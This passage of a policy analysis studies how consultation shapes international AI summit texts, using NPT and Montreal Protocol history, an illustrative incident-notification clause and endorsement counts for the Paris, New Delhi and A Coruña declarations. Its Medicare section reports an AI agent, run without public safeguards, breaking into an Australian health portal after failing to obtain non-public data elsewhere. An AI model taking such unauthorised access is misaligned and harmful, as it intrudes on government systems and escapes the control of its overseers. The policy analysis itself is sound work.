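India pressed for disarmament measures until the end of the negotiations and never signed the NPT. Its public objections revealed little about what would have persuaded it to sign, as an ambassador's secret note to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, shows. In the note, *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) listed four objections: the treaty let the nuclear powers go on making weapons, had no strong link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without the bomb. He called the first "purely tactical" and admitted that it did not carry much conviction.

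Husain advised the government to keep stating its objections but to propose no amendments, because amendments might imply that India would sign if it got them. He also advised against making too much of China, which had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering better security guarantees. *NPT@50*, a study from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, treats Husain's note as evidence that India had decided to reject the treaty well before the superpowers prepared their joint draft. Nine days after the note, the prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, wrote in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968) that India should judge the treaty by its own interests.

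A drafter could have met several of India's public objections and still not gained its signature. According to Harries, India was already moving towards nuclear weapons by the mid-1960s, so the main obstacle was probably the promise never to build any, which was the purpose of the treaty.

Sweden sent precise amendments and moderated its demands when the superpowers refused them, which suggested that it wanted to sign. A summit host can look for the same behavior. A government that objects repeatedly but will not write an amendment may already have decided against the text. Or it may lack a lawyer to draft one, so the host should ask privately whether the government would endorse the text if a particular change were made.

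The nuclear analogy fails for AI in several ways. States without nuclear weapons could trade away the option of building them, because a treaty against their spread would have been pointless unless those states joined. Most states without frontier developers have no similar option to give up. Both superpowers wanted a treaty, whereas the US government opposes global regulation of AI. The 1968 treaty could define nuclear states by the date of their first test, but the list of frontier developers may change within a year.

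### Money and extra time in the Montreal Protocol

Developing countries objected to the Montreal Protocol mostly because of cost, and important states probably did join because of changes to the text. Governments agreed the protocol in 1987 to reduce chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years.

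Neither China nor India signed. Both wanted many more of their citizens to own refrigerators, and the grace period gave them more time but no money for substitutes. They did not want to pay foreign companies to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

Their absence mattered because the limit was generous. About two billion people lived in the two countries in 1990, so a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed them 600,000 tonnes a year, when the whole world used roughly a million. They used far less than that, but growth in their use could have cancelled out much of what other countries were cutting.

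In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Rich and developing countries got equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting.

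The London text also said that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on money and technology reaching them. A country that could not comply for lack of either could tell the other parties, who would then decide what to do. Nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the case. The duty remained workable because the country could not excuse itself, and the deadline for developing countries to stop using CFCs remained 2010.

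China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991 and India a year later. Both had asked for financial help before the London meeting, so the fund agreed there is a likely reason. But the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out more costly. The timing alone cannot show how much each reason contributed.

In London, rich countries accepted that other states' compliance could depend on what the rich countries delivered. The nuclear powers had refused a condition of this kind in 1968. Rich countries had to pay a few hundred million dollars at most in the first three years, while the nuclear powers would have had to limit weapons they considered vital to their security. A state that wants a conditional clause has a better chance if the condition requires little of the other side.

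The ozone analogy also has limits. An official can measure CFCs in kilograms and calculate the cost of replacing them, but nobody can calculate the extra cost of safe AI in the same way. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly, so a ten-year delay for countries that used little did limited harm. An AI agent can enter a network in minutes, so the same delay would leave the country with the weakest defences exposed for ten years. It makes more sense to help such a state in the first week of an AI incident than to exempt it.

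### How the news of the Medicare breach travelled

The June 2026 breach of an Australian health data portal is a real case for testing a clause. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June UTC).

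OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, writing to an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

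The harm seems to have been small. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The government called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the intrusion and the delay, and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email but received no formal notice at the meeting.

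On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One asks officials to consider a duty to report AI incidents within a set time, but there is no rule or start date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report republished by HeadTopics, says that the agent had broken no current law and that companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Australia can impose such a duty on companies that do business there. A small country whose market matters less to OpenAI would find this harder, so it has more to gain from an international commitment.

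### A notification clause in stages

The drafting that follows is an illustration. No government has proposed these clauses, and the requests are invented, although Australia's complaint about the delay is real. A frontier state might begin with this:

> Participants will encourage developers to inform affected governments, in a timely manner and as appropriate, of significant incidents in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to government networks.

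This clause would change nothing in the Medicare case. OpenAI did inform the government, and it could say it did so in a timely manner once it understood what had happened. It could also say that the incident was minor and therefore not "significant". The clause does not specify whom to inform, so an email to a public inbox would be enough.

**The affected state** would ask for a deadline, a named recipient and a description of what the agent had read or changed. It would want the clause to cover hospitals, banks and power companies as well as government offices. It might also want to hear about failed attempts, since the agent had tried another institute before it reached Medicare. Reporting every failed attempt separately could make the useful notices hard to find, but the company could list the attempts in its report on a successful entry.

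A deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach has no effect if nobody checks for breaches. The affected state would therefore ask for a regular review of agent records. Checking billions of runs quickly may be impossible, so the drafters could limit the review to runs in which a system without its public safeguards could reach the internet. That review would have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

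**The data-centre host** would worry about being held responsible for what its foreign customers do. Malaysia, for example, would not want to inspect every computation in a rented building, and the building's owner may have promised customers confidentiality. Its government could agree to have records preserved on request, as long as the clause created no general duty to monitor. In return, it would want to be told if an agent had used computers on its territory, because the victim's investigators might trace the attack there first.

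**The state with no response team** might be unable to act on even a perfect notice. It would ask to name a regional team as its contact, and for engineers to fix the vulnerability and check whether the agent had left anything behind. It would also want the company to pay, since the company's system caused the problem.

In the revised clause, an operator is the company that runs the AI system, and the home state is the state where that company is based.

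> 1. Each state will name one contact that can receive notices at any hour. It may choose a regional response team.
> 2. Each home state will ensure, by law or by agreement with the companies, that operators of frontier AI systems:
>    - review within 30 days the records of any run in which a system without its public safeguards could reach the internet;
>    - notify the affected state's contact within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a system has entered a government or essential-service network without permission;
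>    - say in that notice, as far as they know, when and how the system entered and what it read, changed or left behind;
>    - send a full report within 30 days, including failed attempts by the same system on other networks in that state, and keep the records for a year.
> 3. The home state may delay a notice by up to seven days to protect a criminal investigation, and will explain the delay afterwards.
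> 4. A state that hosts data centres will ensure that relevant records are preserved for 90 days when an affected state asks. It has no duty to monitor customers. The operator will tell the host state if the system used computers on its territory.
> 5. The affected state's contact will acknowledge a notice and pass it to the responsible national officials within 24 hours. The state will keep details of the weakness confidential until it is repaired, for up to 90 days, and will count a prompt notice in the operator's favour when setting any penalty.
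> 6. If an affected state has no response team, the home state will arrange technical help within 48 hours of a request, at the operator's expense, for up to ten working days.
> 7. This commitment does not cover operations that a government has ordered.

Most of the changes from the first table appear here. The reduced penalty gives frontier companies a reason to report, the duties differ between kinds of state, and poorer states have a right to receive help. The scope of the record review is narrower than an affected state would like. The verb "will ensure" is stronger than "encourage", but the home state can choose how to keep the promise.

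The Medicare dates allow a rough comparison with a simple 72-hour deadline. The middle column assumes that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, although it may have known slightly earlier.

| Stage | What happened | With only a 72-hour deadline | With the revised clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to the company's record of it | 54 days | 54 days | 30 days |
| From that record to the notice | 29 days | 3 days | 3 days |
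| From the notice to the responsible national officials | 9 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | 66 days | 34 days |

The revised clause would have cut the total by 58 days, or almost two-thirds, provided that the reviewers recognised the breach when they saw it. Eight of those days come from a duty the clause places on Australia, the victim. Australia might not have suggested that duty if it had been the only state to comment.

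### Would a frontier state still accept it?

Frontier states have accepted something similar before. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying the states radiation might reach and one on assistance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both. The notification convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, so the revised clause is stricter. However, radiation monitors in other countries can reveal an accident that a government tries to hide, while the victim of an AI agent may never notice the agent.

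The United States would have practical reasons to agree. American networks are also at risk from other countries' agents, and American companies would probably prefer one procedure to dozens of national ones with different deadlines and penalties. A 72-hour deadline is familiar to them, because the EU's data protection law already gives companies that long to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. The government could add the duties to its voluntary testing agreements with developers without asking Congress for a law. But the duties would not cover companies without such an agreement, and companies that had one could leave if they disliked it.

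Washington would almost certainly insist on the exception in paragraph 7, since no government will announce its own spying. A dishonest government could misuse the exception by calling an accident an operation, but the clause would still cover the Medicare case and other accidents. An open-ended exception for "national security" would be much worse, because the home state alone could decide when it applied. Husain made the same complaint in 1968 about an American and British offer to open civilian nuclear sites to inspectors, subject to national security. He noted that anything could be hidden under the guise of a weapons programme.

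China might find the content of the notice harder to accept than the deadline. Its 2021 rules restrict sharing undisclosed software weaknesses with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier, so a Chinese company might not be free to explain how its agent got in. Beijing could make an exception for these notices. Otherwise the drafters could let the company tell the software's supplier how the agent got in and tell the affected state everything else, including the supplier's name.

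The revised clause as a whole is probably too demanding for an American administration that opposes global regulation. The paragraphs on contacts, confidentiality and assistance should be the easiest to agree on, and the 72-hour deadline is plausible in a political commitment. The record review would be the hardest, because it takes up companies' staff time even when nothing has gone wrong and may turn up incidents they would prefer not to find. If the other states had to give up that review to keep the rest, the Medicare total would rise from 34 days to 58, still about five weeks shorter than the actual total.

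## Checking whether consultation won support: Paris, New Delhi and the military AI summits

A clause that meets other governments' requests, like the revised one on AI incidents, should be easier for them to endorse. Three summit texts allow a rough check of this. France issued the first in Paris in February 2025, and India issued the second in New Delhi a year later. The third, on military AI, comes from a summit Spain held in A Coruña two weeks before New Delhi. Each text followed months or even years of consultation, but the number of endorsing states ranges from 45 to 90.

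### Paris: seven months of talks and a new government in Washington

France started early. It told other EU governments in a note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the EU, 2024), that President Emmanuel Macron had put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge of the preparations, with five thematic envoys to help her. These envoys worked with contact groups of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which had been suggesting results for the summit since June 2024. Bouverot also reported regularly to a steering committee that, according to the British trade association techUK (2025), represented over 30 countries.

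The group on governance left the fullest record. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, report that the group they chaired for India and France brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Its members looked for points of consensus and listed the fields that AI governance should cover, but reached no conclusion on how to make national standards and policies compatible. They also reviewed existing initiatives but did not publish the review, because it relied on what each organisation had declared about itself and the rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those declarations. The co-chairs did not name the 29 states, so outsiders cannot tell whether those states were more likely than others to endorse the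 result.

By November 2024, France wanted the summit to produce a platform to help countries build AI capacity, better information and standards on AI's environmental effects, and clearer global governance. The final statement included the first two, as a platform for public interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. Nick Moës, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, said that the observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit, according to Transformer's *Leaked*. This is the clearest sign of outside influence in the statement, but the recommendations came from a civil society consultation, and France had planned something on the environment anyway.

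Most of the other known changes weakened the statement. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compares an early draft with the final version. In the draft, governments committed themselves to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version, they only noted those commitments, and a passage on the network of AI safety institutes was left out. Hersey also saw the documents behind *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025), which reports that by 4 February the drafters had lowered their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and governance, and had given the UN a larger place and the OECD a smaller one. The shift towards the UN may have come from non-frontier states, since all of them have a seat there and most are outside the OECD.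 It could just as well have come from France, which had told its EU partners that it wanted to build on the UN's work.

The last-minute change that removed the mapping of AI governance only restored older wording. The adopted sentence, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), had already appeared in the 30 January draft that Transformer published. Two versions may have been circulating at once. Either way, the drafters spent some of their last days on a sentence that imposes no obligations.

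The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The two refusals that drew the most attention, by the UK and the US, had little in common.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement. A minister, Twycross (2025), wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). PYMNTS reported a British government source as saying that the statement contained language that troubled the government and that it had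 been unable to amend. If this is right, the drafters heard Britain's objection but kept their wording, and Britain did not sign. Neither the source nor the minister identified the wording.

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. President Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, the day before EU officials discussed the draft for the second time. Any American who took part in the preparations during 2024 spoke for President Biden's government, and the organisers had only three weeks before the summit to consult the new one.

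France had good reason to expect the refusal, since Transformer had predicted it from the draft alone the week before the summit. France still kept the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. That may have been reasonable, because removing them could have annoyed some of the governments that had already agreed to the text. It would also have been difficult to satisfy both London and Washington. London said it wanted more on governance and security, but more detail on global governance would probably have made the text even less attractive to Washington.

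### New Delhi: seven groups and ten uses of "voluntary"

The foreign co-chairs of India's seven working groups, which it called chakras, could influence the material before a full text existed. Nalwoga (2026) reports in *India AI Impact Summit*, written for the African policy group CIPESA, that Rwanda, for example, co-chaired the group on human capital, in line with its plan to become a centre of AI research.

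The declaration has a section on each group's subject, so the results are easy to trace. The wording in the table comes from the adopted text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Section | Scheme or document | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of use cases | Took note of it |
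| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Recognised its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Took note of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging practices | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Took note of them |
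| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognised that the principles "would guide" them; took note of the playbook |

In the declaration, governments "take note" six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The revised draft of 10 February, which EU member states received as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same counts. The late corrections and the completed list of endorsers did not change what a government commits to.

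The consultation may still have had an effect. The draft had already been revised, and it reached Brussels nine days before the leaders met, when most of the bargaining was presumably over. Comparing that draft with the final text shows only that nobody obtained anything in the last week. A fair test would compare the working groups' papers of late 2025 with the first full draft.

A comparison with the Paris statement is more revealing because it shows what kind of text the same American government was willing to endorse.

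| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Diversity and gender equality | Both mentioned | No mention |
| Environment | Sustainable AI, an energy observatory | Energy-efficient AI, demands on natural resources |
| The UN | The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel | No mention |
| Safety | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul, company pledges noted | "Secure" and "trustworthy" AI, but not the word "safety" |
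| National sovereignty | No mention of the word | Governments will respect it |

The New Delhi declaration left out almost everything that had reportedly bothered Washington in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had stayed out of the previous year's text. India may have written the declaration with Washington in mind, or it may have preferred this language itself. Its government also had much else to discuss with the Americans, and the two countries issued a bilateral declaration on the Friday of the summit, according to an AFP story in Arab News.

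Britain also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is harder to reconcile with its explanation for not signing in Paris. The declaration contains less on global governance than the Paris statement did, and it refers to security in AI systems but not to national security. If those two gaps had decided Britain's position in February 2025, they should have kept it from endorsing the New Delhi text as well. Britain may not have wanted to stand apart from the United States in either year. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British AI safety institute, had told Transformer before Paris that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. Or Britain may have objected to a particular phrase in the Paris statement, as the unnamed source suggested, and found nothing equivalent in the New Delhi declaration. A host that accepted the official explanation would have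 added a paragraph on national security, which might not have won Britain's support.

### The endorsers by region

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two organisations for New Delhi, the total on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and, most recently, Colombia have since joined, bringing the ministry's list to 90 countries and the same two organisations.

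The next table sorts the endorsers by the UN's regional groups and adds Paris and A Coruña for comparison. It counts the United States with the Western group, although it is formally an observer there, and omits the Vatican, which endorsed the Paris statement but isn't a UN member. The A Coruña figures come from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| UN regional group | Members | Paris | New Delhi | A Coruña |
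|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 7 (13%) | 12 (22%) | 4 (7%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11 (20%) | 24 (44%) | 6 (11%) |
| Eastern European | 23 | 14 (61%) | 16 (70%) | 10 (43%) |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 (12%) | 13 (39%) | 3 (9%) |
| Western European and others | 29 | 21 (72%) | 25 (86%) | 22 (76%) |
| All | 193 | 57 (30%) | 90 (47%) | 45 (23%) |

Even in New Delhi, the Western group was overrepresented, with 28% of the endorsing states and 15% of the UN's members. The African group was underrepresented, with 13% of the endorsing states and 28% of the members. But two-thirds of the net increase in endorsing states since Paris came from the Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups, which gives some support to India's claim to speak to the global South.

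Which states endorsed seems to have depended partly on the host. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka, all neighbours of India, endorsed in New Delhi but not in Paris. Pakistan endorsed in A Coruña but not in New Delhi, probably because of its relations with India. Seven of the 58 countries on the Paris list did not endorse in New Delhi: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Of these, Monaco and Djibouti have unusually close ties with France.

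### Why so few African states endorsed in New Delhi

Nalwoga counts 11 African endorsers and calls the summit a missed opportunity for the continent. The ministry's list has 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The difference hardly affects her argument. More than a hundred countries took part in the summit, not 92 as she writes. That is the number of endorsers on the ministry's list, including the two organisations.

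She offers two explanations, either that India consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match African priorities. She cites no government that gave either reason, so the evidence for both is circumstantial.

Consultation may have been poor, but Nalwoga mentions African participation in the preparatory working groups, and Rwanda had a better position in them than most European states. She mainly criticizes the summit itself, where few Africans spoke in the high-level sessions and African civil society and academics were largely sidelined.

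The declaration probably covered the subjects governments cared about. It is mostly about affordable access, skills and shared research facilities, and governments put capacity-building first when the UN asked them a few months later. The mismatch is more likely to have been in substance, since the declaration provides no money for any of this and so offered nothing concrete to a finance minister looking for a data centre or cheaper connections.

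Absence from the summit explains more than either of these. According to Nalwoga, the only African heads of state who attended came from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers came from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Five of those six countries endorsed the declaration, as did seven of the other 48 African states, or about 15%. A president or minister who attends can agree to a text on the spot, and officials at home have a reason to prepare the paperwork. The causation may also run the other way, because a government that likes a summit is more likely to send its president. Nalwoga lists limited money for attending global policy meetings among the obstacles African governments face, and a week in New Delhi for a minister and staff is expensive for a small ministry.

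Some delegations may have attended without authority to endorse anything, since India released the final version only after the summit had ended. However, a government that lacked a mandate on 21 February could have joined in March. Four countries joined late, three of them Latin American and none African. For any other government that had lacked a mandate, either approval never came or nobody was still asking for it.

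Opposition is the least likely explanation. Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, which were all more demanding than the New Delhi one. Ghana, which is not on the New Delhi list, had endorsed the text on military AI two weeks earlier. It is hard to see what either could have objected to in a set of voluntary playbooks. Many governments probably had no particular reason to sign and no official responsible for doing so. A phone call from an Indian ambassador in the week after the summit might have added more African endorsements than another month of working groups.

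### The military AI summits

The AI summits don't cover military uses, and the EU's copy of the Paris statement has a footnote limiting it to civilian AI. A separate series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in 2023, and three summits have taken place so far.

| Summit | Attendance | Endorsing states | United States | China |
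|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 2,000 people from around 100 countries | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Governments of more than 90 countries | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | More than 80 delegations, over 1,500 people registered | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The attendance figures for A Coruña come from *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 80 delegations include international organisations as well as countries. As in New Delhi, the number of countries agreeing to the text rose after the meeting. Digital Pakistan, a news site, reported that 35 of 85 countries had agreed, and the Spanish ministry now lists 45.

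The Hague text was a short call to action. Before the second summit, the organisers held regional meetings in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and one online for Europe and North America, all in the first half of 2024. Defence and foreign ministries that had never written a policy on military AI could raise their concerns at these meetings, months before a text existed. This consultation was careful and early by the standards of the AI summits.

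The number of endorsers then barely changed, from about 60 to 61. But the Seoul text was more demanding than its predecessor. It set out what risk assessments should cover and added a passage on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Keeping the support of about 60 governments while making the text more specific may be a success. China attended but did not endorse the text, and a regional meeting in Singapore was never likely to change its position on nuclear weapons.

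This comparison is the closest available to a before-and-after test, because the regional meetings were new while the summit series, the main organisers and the American administration stayed the same. It would be stronger if the organisers had asked the governments that attended the regional meetings but withheld their endorsement why they did so.

Seventeen months later, Spain wanted to go further and thought the time had come for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*). The outcome document, REAIM (2026), invites governments to train soldiers on an AI system before they use it, keep audit trails, report incidents, review new weapons for legality and consider crisis communication arrangements. It encourages each government to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also asks governments to anticipate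 advances, up to artificial superintelligence, that may outpace their testing methods. A defence ministry that took the list seriously would have work to do, although many of the verbs are soft and the document calls for armed forces to exchange information only where that is consistent with national security.

The A Coruña text does not include the passage on nuclear weapons. If that passage had been China's only objection in Seoul, China could have endorsed the new text. Digital Pakistan attributes the two refusals to geopolitical tension and different approaches to military AI, but a drafter could not work out which clause to change from so general an explanation.

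Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile, which hosted the 2024 regional meetings, all endorsed in A Coruña, even though the two leading military powers in AI did not. Most of the hosts' neighbours did not endorse either, and only four African and three Latin American and Caribbean states did. Hosting a consultation seems to go with lasting support, though the organisers presumably approached governments that were already sympathetic. Attending one nearby seems to have had less effect, or an effect that had worn off by 2026.

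### What the numbers can and cannot show

This table compares the three most recent texts. The last row is a judgement, based on the wording, of what a government would have to do differently after endorsing each one.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Five tracks from June 2024; governance group with 29 states | Seven working groups with foreign co-chairs | Regional meetings in 2024, before the previous summit |
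| Known changes to the text | Monitoring and safety institutes dropped | None of substance after 10 February | More practical steps than in 2024, no passage on nuclear weapons |
| Endorsing states | 58 | 90 | 45 |
| Refusals or absences | United States, United Kingdom | Most African states | United States, China |
| New work for an endorser | Almost none, except for founders of the AI platform | None | Training, audit trails, risk assessments, a focal point |

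Of the three texts, those that require more have fewer endorsements. This fits the finding that environmental agreements with specific obligations attract fewer members. But three texts are far too few to establish a pattern, and the A Coruña text deals with weapons, on which governments are more cautious however a text is worded.

New Delhi was the most successful of the three by number of endorsements. Australia and the United States both endorsed its declaration, but nothing in it obliged OpenAI or the American government to tell Canberra anything when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal four months later. The Paris statement would not have helped either. China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is rare and may be useful to the next host as a sign that these governments will still agree to a common text.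 However, it is very little evidence of whether they would accept a duty.

The change of government in Washington certainly affected the number of endorsements, and it is probably why the United States did not sign in Paris. It is less clear whether it also explains the American refusal in A Coruña, since the Biden administration endorsed the two earlier military texts but never saw this one. It cannot explain the difference between A Coruña and New Delhi, because the same American and Chinese governments refused the first text and endorsed the second within about two weeks. The subject, the wording or the host must account for that difference, but all three changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated. The passages on diversity and the climate that reportedly annoyed Washington in Paris cannot fully explain the American refusals, because the A Coruña text has no such passages and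 the United States still refused it.

The host's diplomacy is the hardest influence to measure. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describe each AI summit as a tussle between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry. Those ambitions include investment. France announced more than €109 billion in investment around its summit, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a "$200 billion boost" for India in the same headline as the declaration. A government that hopes for a share of such projects, or simply wants good relations with the host, may endorse a harmless text without reading the working groups' papers.

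Consultation can itself lead to softer wording, although the two are often treated as rival explanations for why states endorse a text. In Paris, the promise of monitoring disappeared while governments were sending comments, and the simplest explanation is that at least one of them asked for its removal. If so, consultation did win support there, but the text lost the one passage that would have let anyone check on the companies. A host that reports only the number of endorsers will miss this loss.

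Britain apparently asked for a change, did not get it, and declined to sign. Its case suggests a more useful test than the totals do. If hosts recorded what each government requested and what happened to the request, researchers could compare states that got their changes with states that did not at the same summit. Governments that ask for amendments have at least shown some interest in the text, so this comparison would be fairer than one between states that took part in a working group and states that never answered.

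Suppose that 40 governments had asked for changes to the Paris statement and the drafters had accepted requests from 20 of them. If 18 of those 20 had endorsed the statement, compared with 11 of the other 20, that gap would be better evidence that consultation won support than any of the figures above. Some of the gap might still arise because drafters find it easier to accept requests from friendly governments, which would have signed anyway. But if a government had said in its request that it would not sign without a certain change, and then signed once the change was made, the drafters could be fairly confident that the change was the reason.

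## Judging whether the process was legitimate

A government that asked for a change, got it and then signed has shown that it accepts the text, but not that the process was fair. If a host gives forty small delegations good hotel rooms and a photograph with the president, then ignores all their requests, some may still go home content. A more careful host may lose support because a rival government spreads a false story about its draft.

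Researchers distinguish sociological legitimacy from normative legitimacy. Sociological legitimacy is whether states and citizens accept that somebody has the right to make a decision, which surveys can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether they ought to accept it, and deciding that requires an argument about fairness.

### Input, throughput and output

The usual terms for legitimacy come from studies of the European Union. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, argued that the EU could justify its authority through participation by the people, which he called input legitimacy, or by solving problems for the people, which he called output legitimacy (as summarised in Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*). In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the two and depends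 on whether officials are competent, explain their decisions, publish their papers and listen to people outside government.

For a summit text, input legitimacy comes from who takes part, throughput legitimacy from how the host runs the process, and output legitimacy from what the text achieves. Schmidt put consultation under throughput, though it may look like input. She argued that strong input can partly make up for poor results, and good results for weak input, but good throughput can't make up for either. Bad throughput, such as bias or corruption, can discredit both input and results.

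If she is right, prompt translations and a full table of replies cannot give Fiji what it would have had as a co-author of the text. Her view seems slightly too strict for a summit. A trade association that comments on an EU law has to obey the law anyway, but a state can refuse to endorse a declaration. The state's comments therefore have some of the force of a vote if the host wants its endorsement.

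### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global institutions in 2006. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test on its own, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak state may have no real alternative to consenting. A worldwide democracy was too strong a test, because nobody can build one in the near future. Their own standard has several parts:

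- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures.
- Outsiders can obtain the information they need to judge it, and can challenge both its conduct and the terms on which it answers for that conduct.

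Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions that make rules and expect states to follow them. A declaration that only takes note of a few playbooks hardly needs to meet it. The standard would matter much more if a summit text became a condition for buying chips or using a frontier model.

### Who should have a say

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Many non-frontier states argue something close to this, but the principle is hard to apply. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can list those people beforehand. Counting everyone any possible decision might affect would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. For example, a pause in training large models could affect a patient in Lima waiting for a new drug and a chip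 worker in Taiwan.

The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to those who would have to obey a rule. Under it, Kenya has little claim to help write a rule for American developers, but a strong claim to help write a chip-tracking rule that its customs officers would apply.

The same text can meet one of the standards and fail another. Suppose the United States and China write a commitment under which their developers test new models for skill at cyberattacks and share a summary of the results with any government that asks. The two governments send the draft to every UN member and allow eight weeks for comments. They revise two clauses and publish their reasons for rejecting the other requests. No other state has a vote. Most democracies endorse the result, and over the next two years attacks by AI agents become rarer.

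| Standard | Verdict on the example | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Weak | Other states join the drafting group |
| Throughput | Good | The two governments turn out to have kept a second draft secret |
| Output | Good | Attacks in languages that the tests ignored become more common |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Probably passes | Outsiders cannot check the summaries, or democracies withdraw their support |
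| All affected | Fails | States exposed to attacks get a share in the decision |
| All subjected | Passes | The text also requires other states to block untested models |

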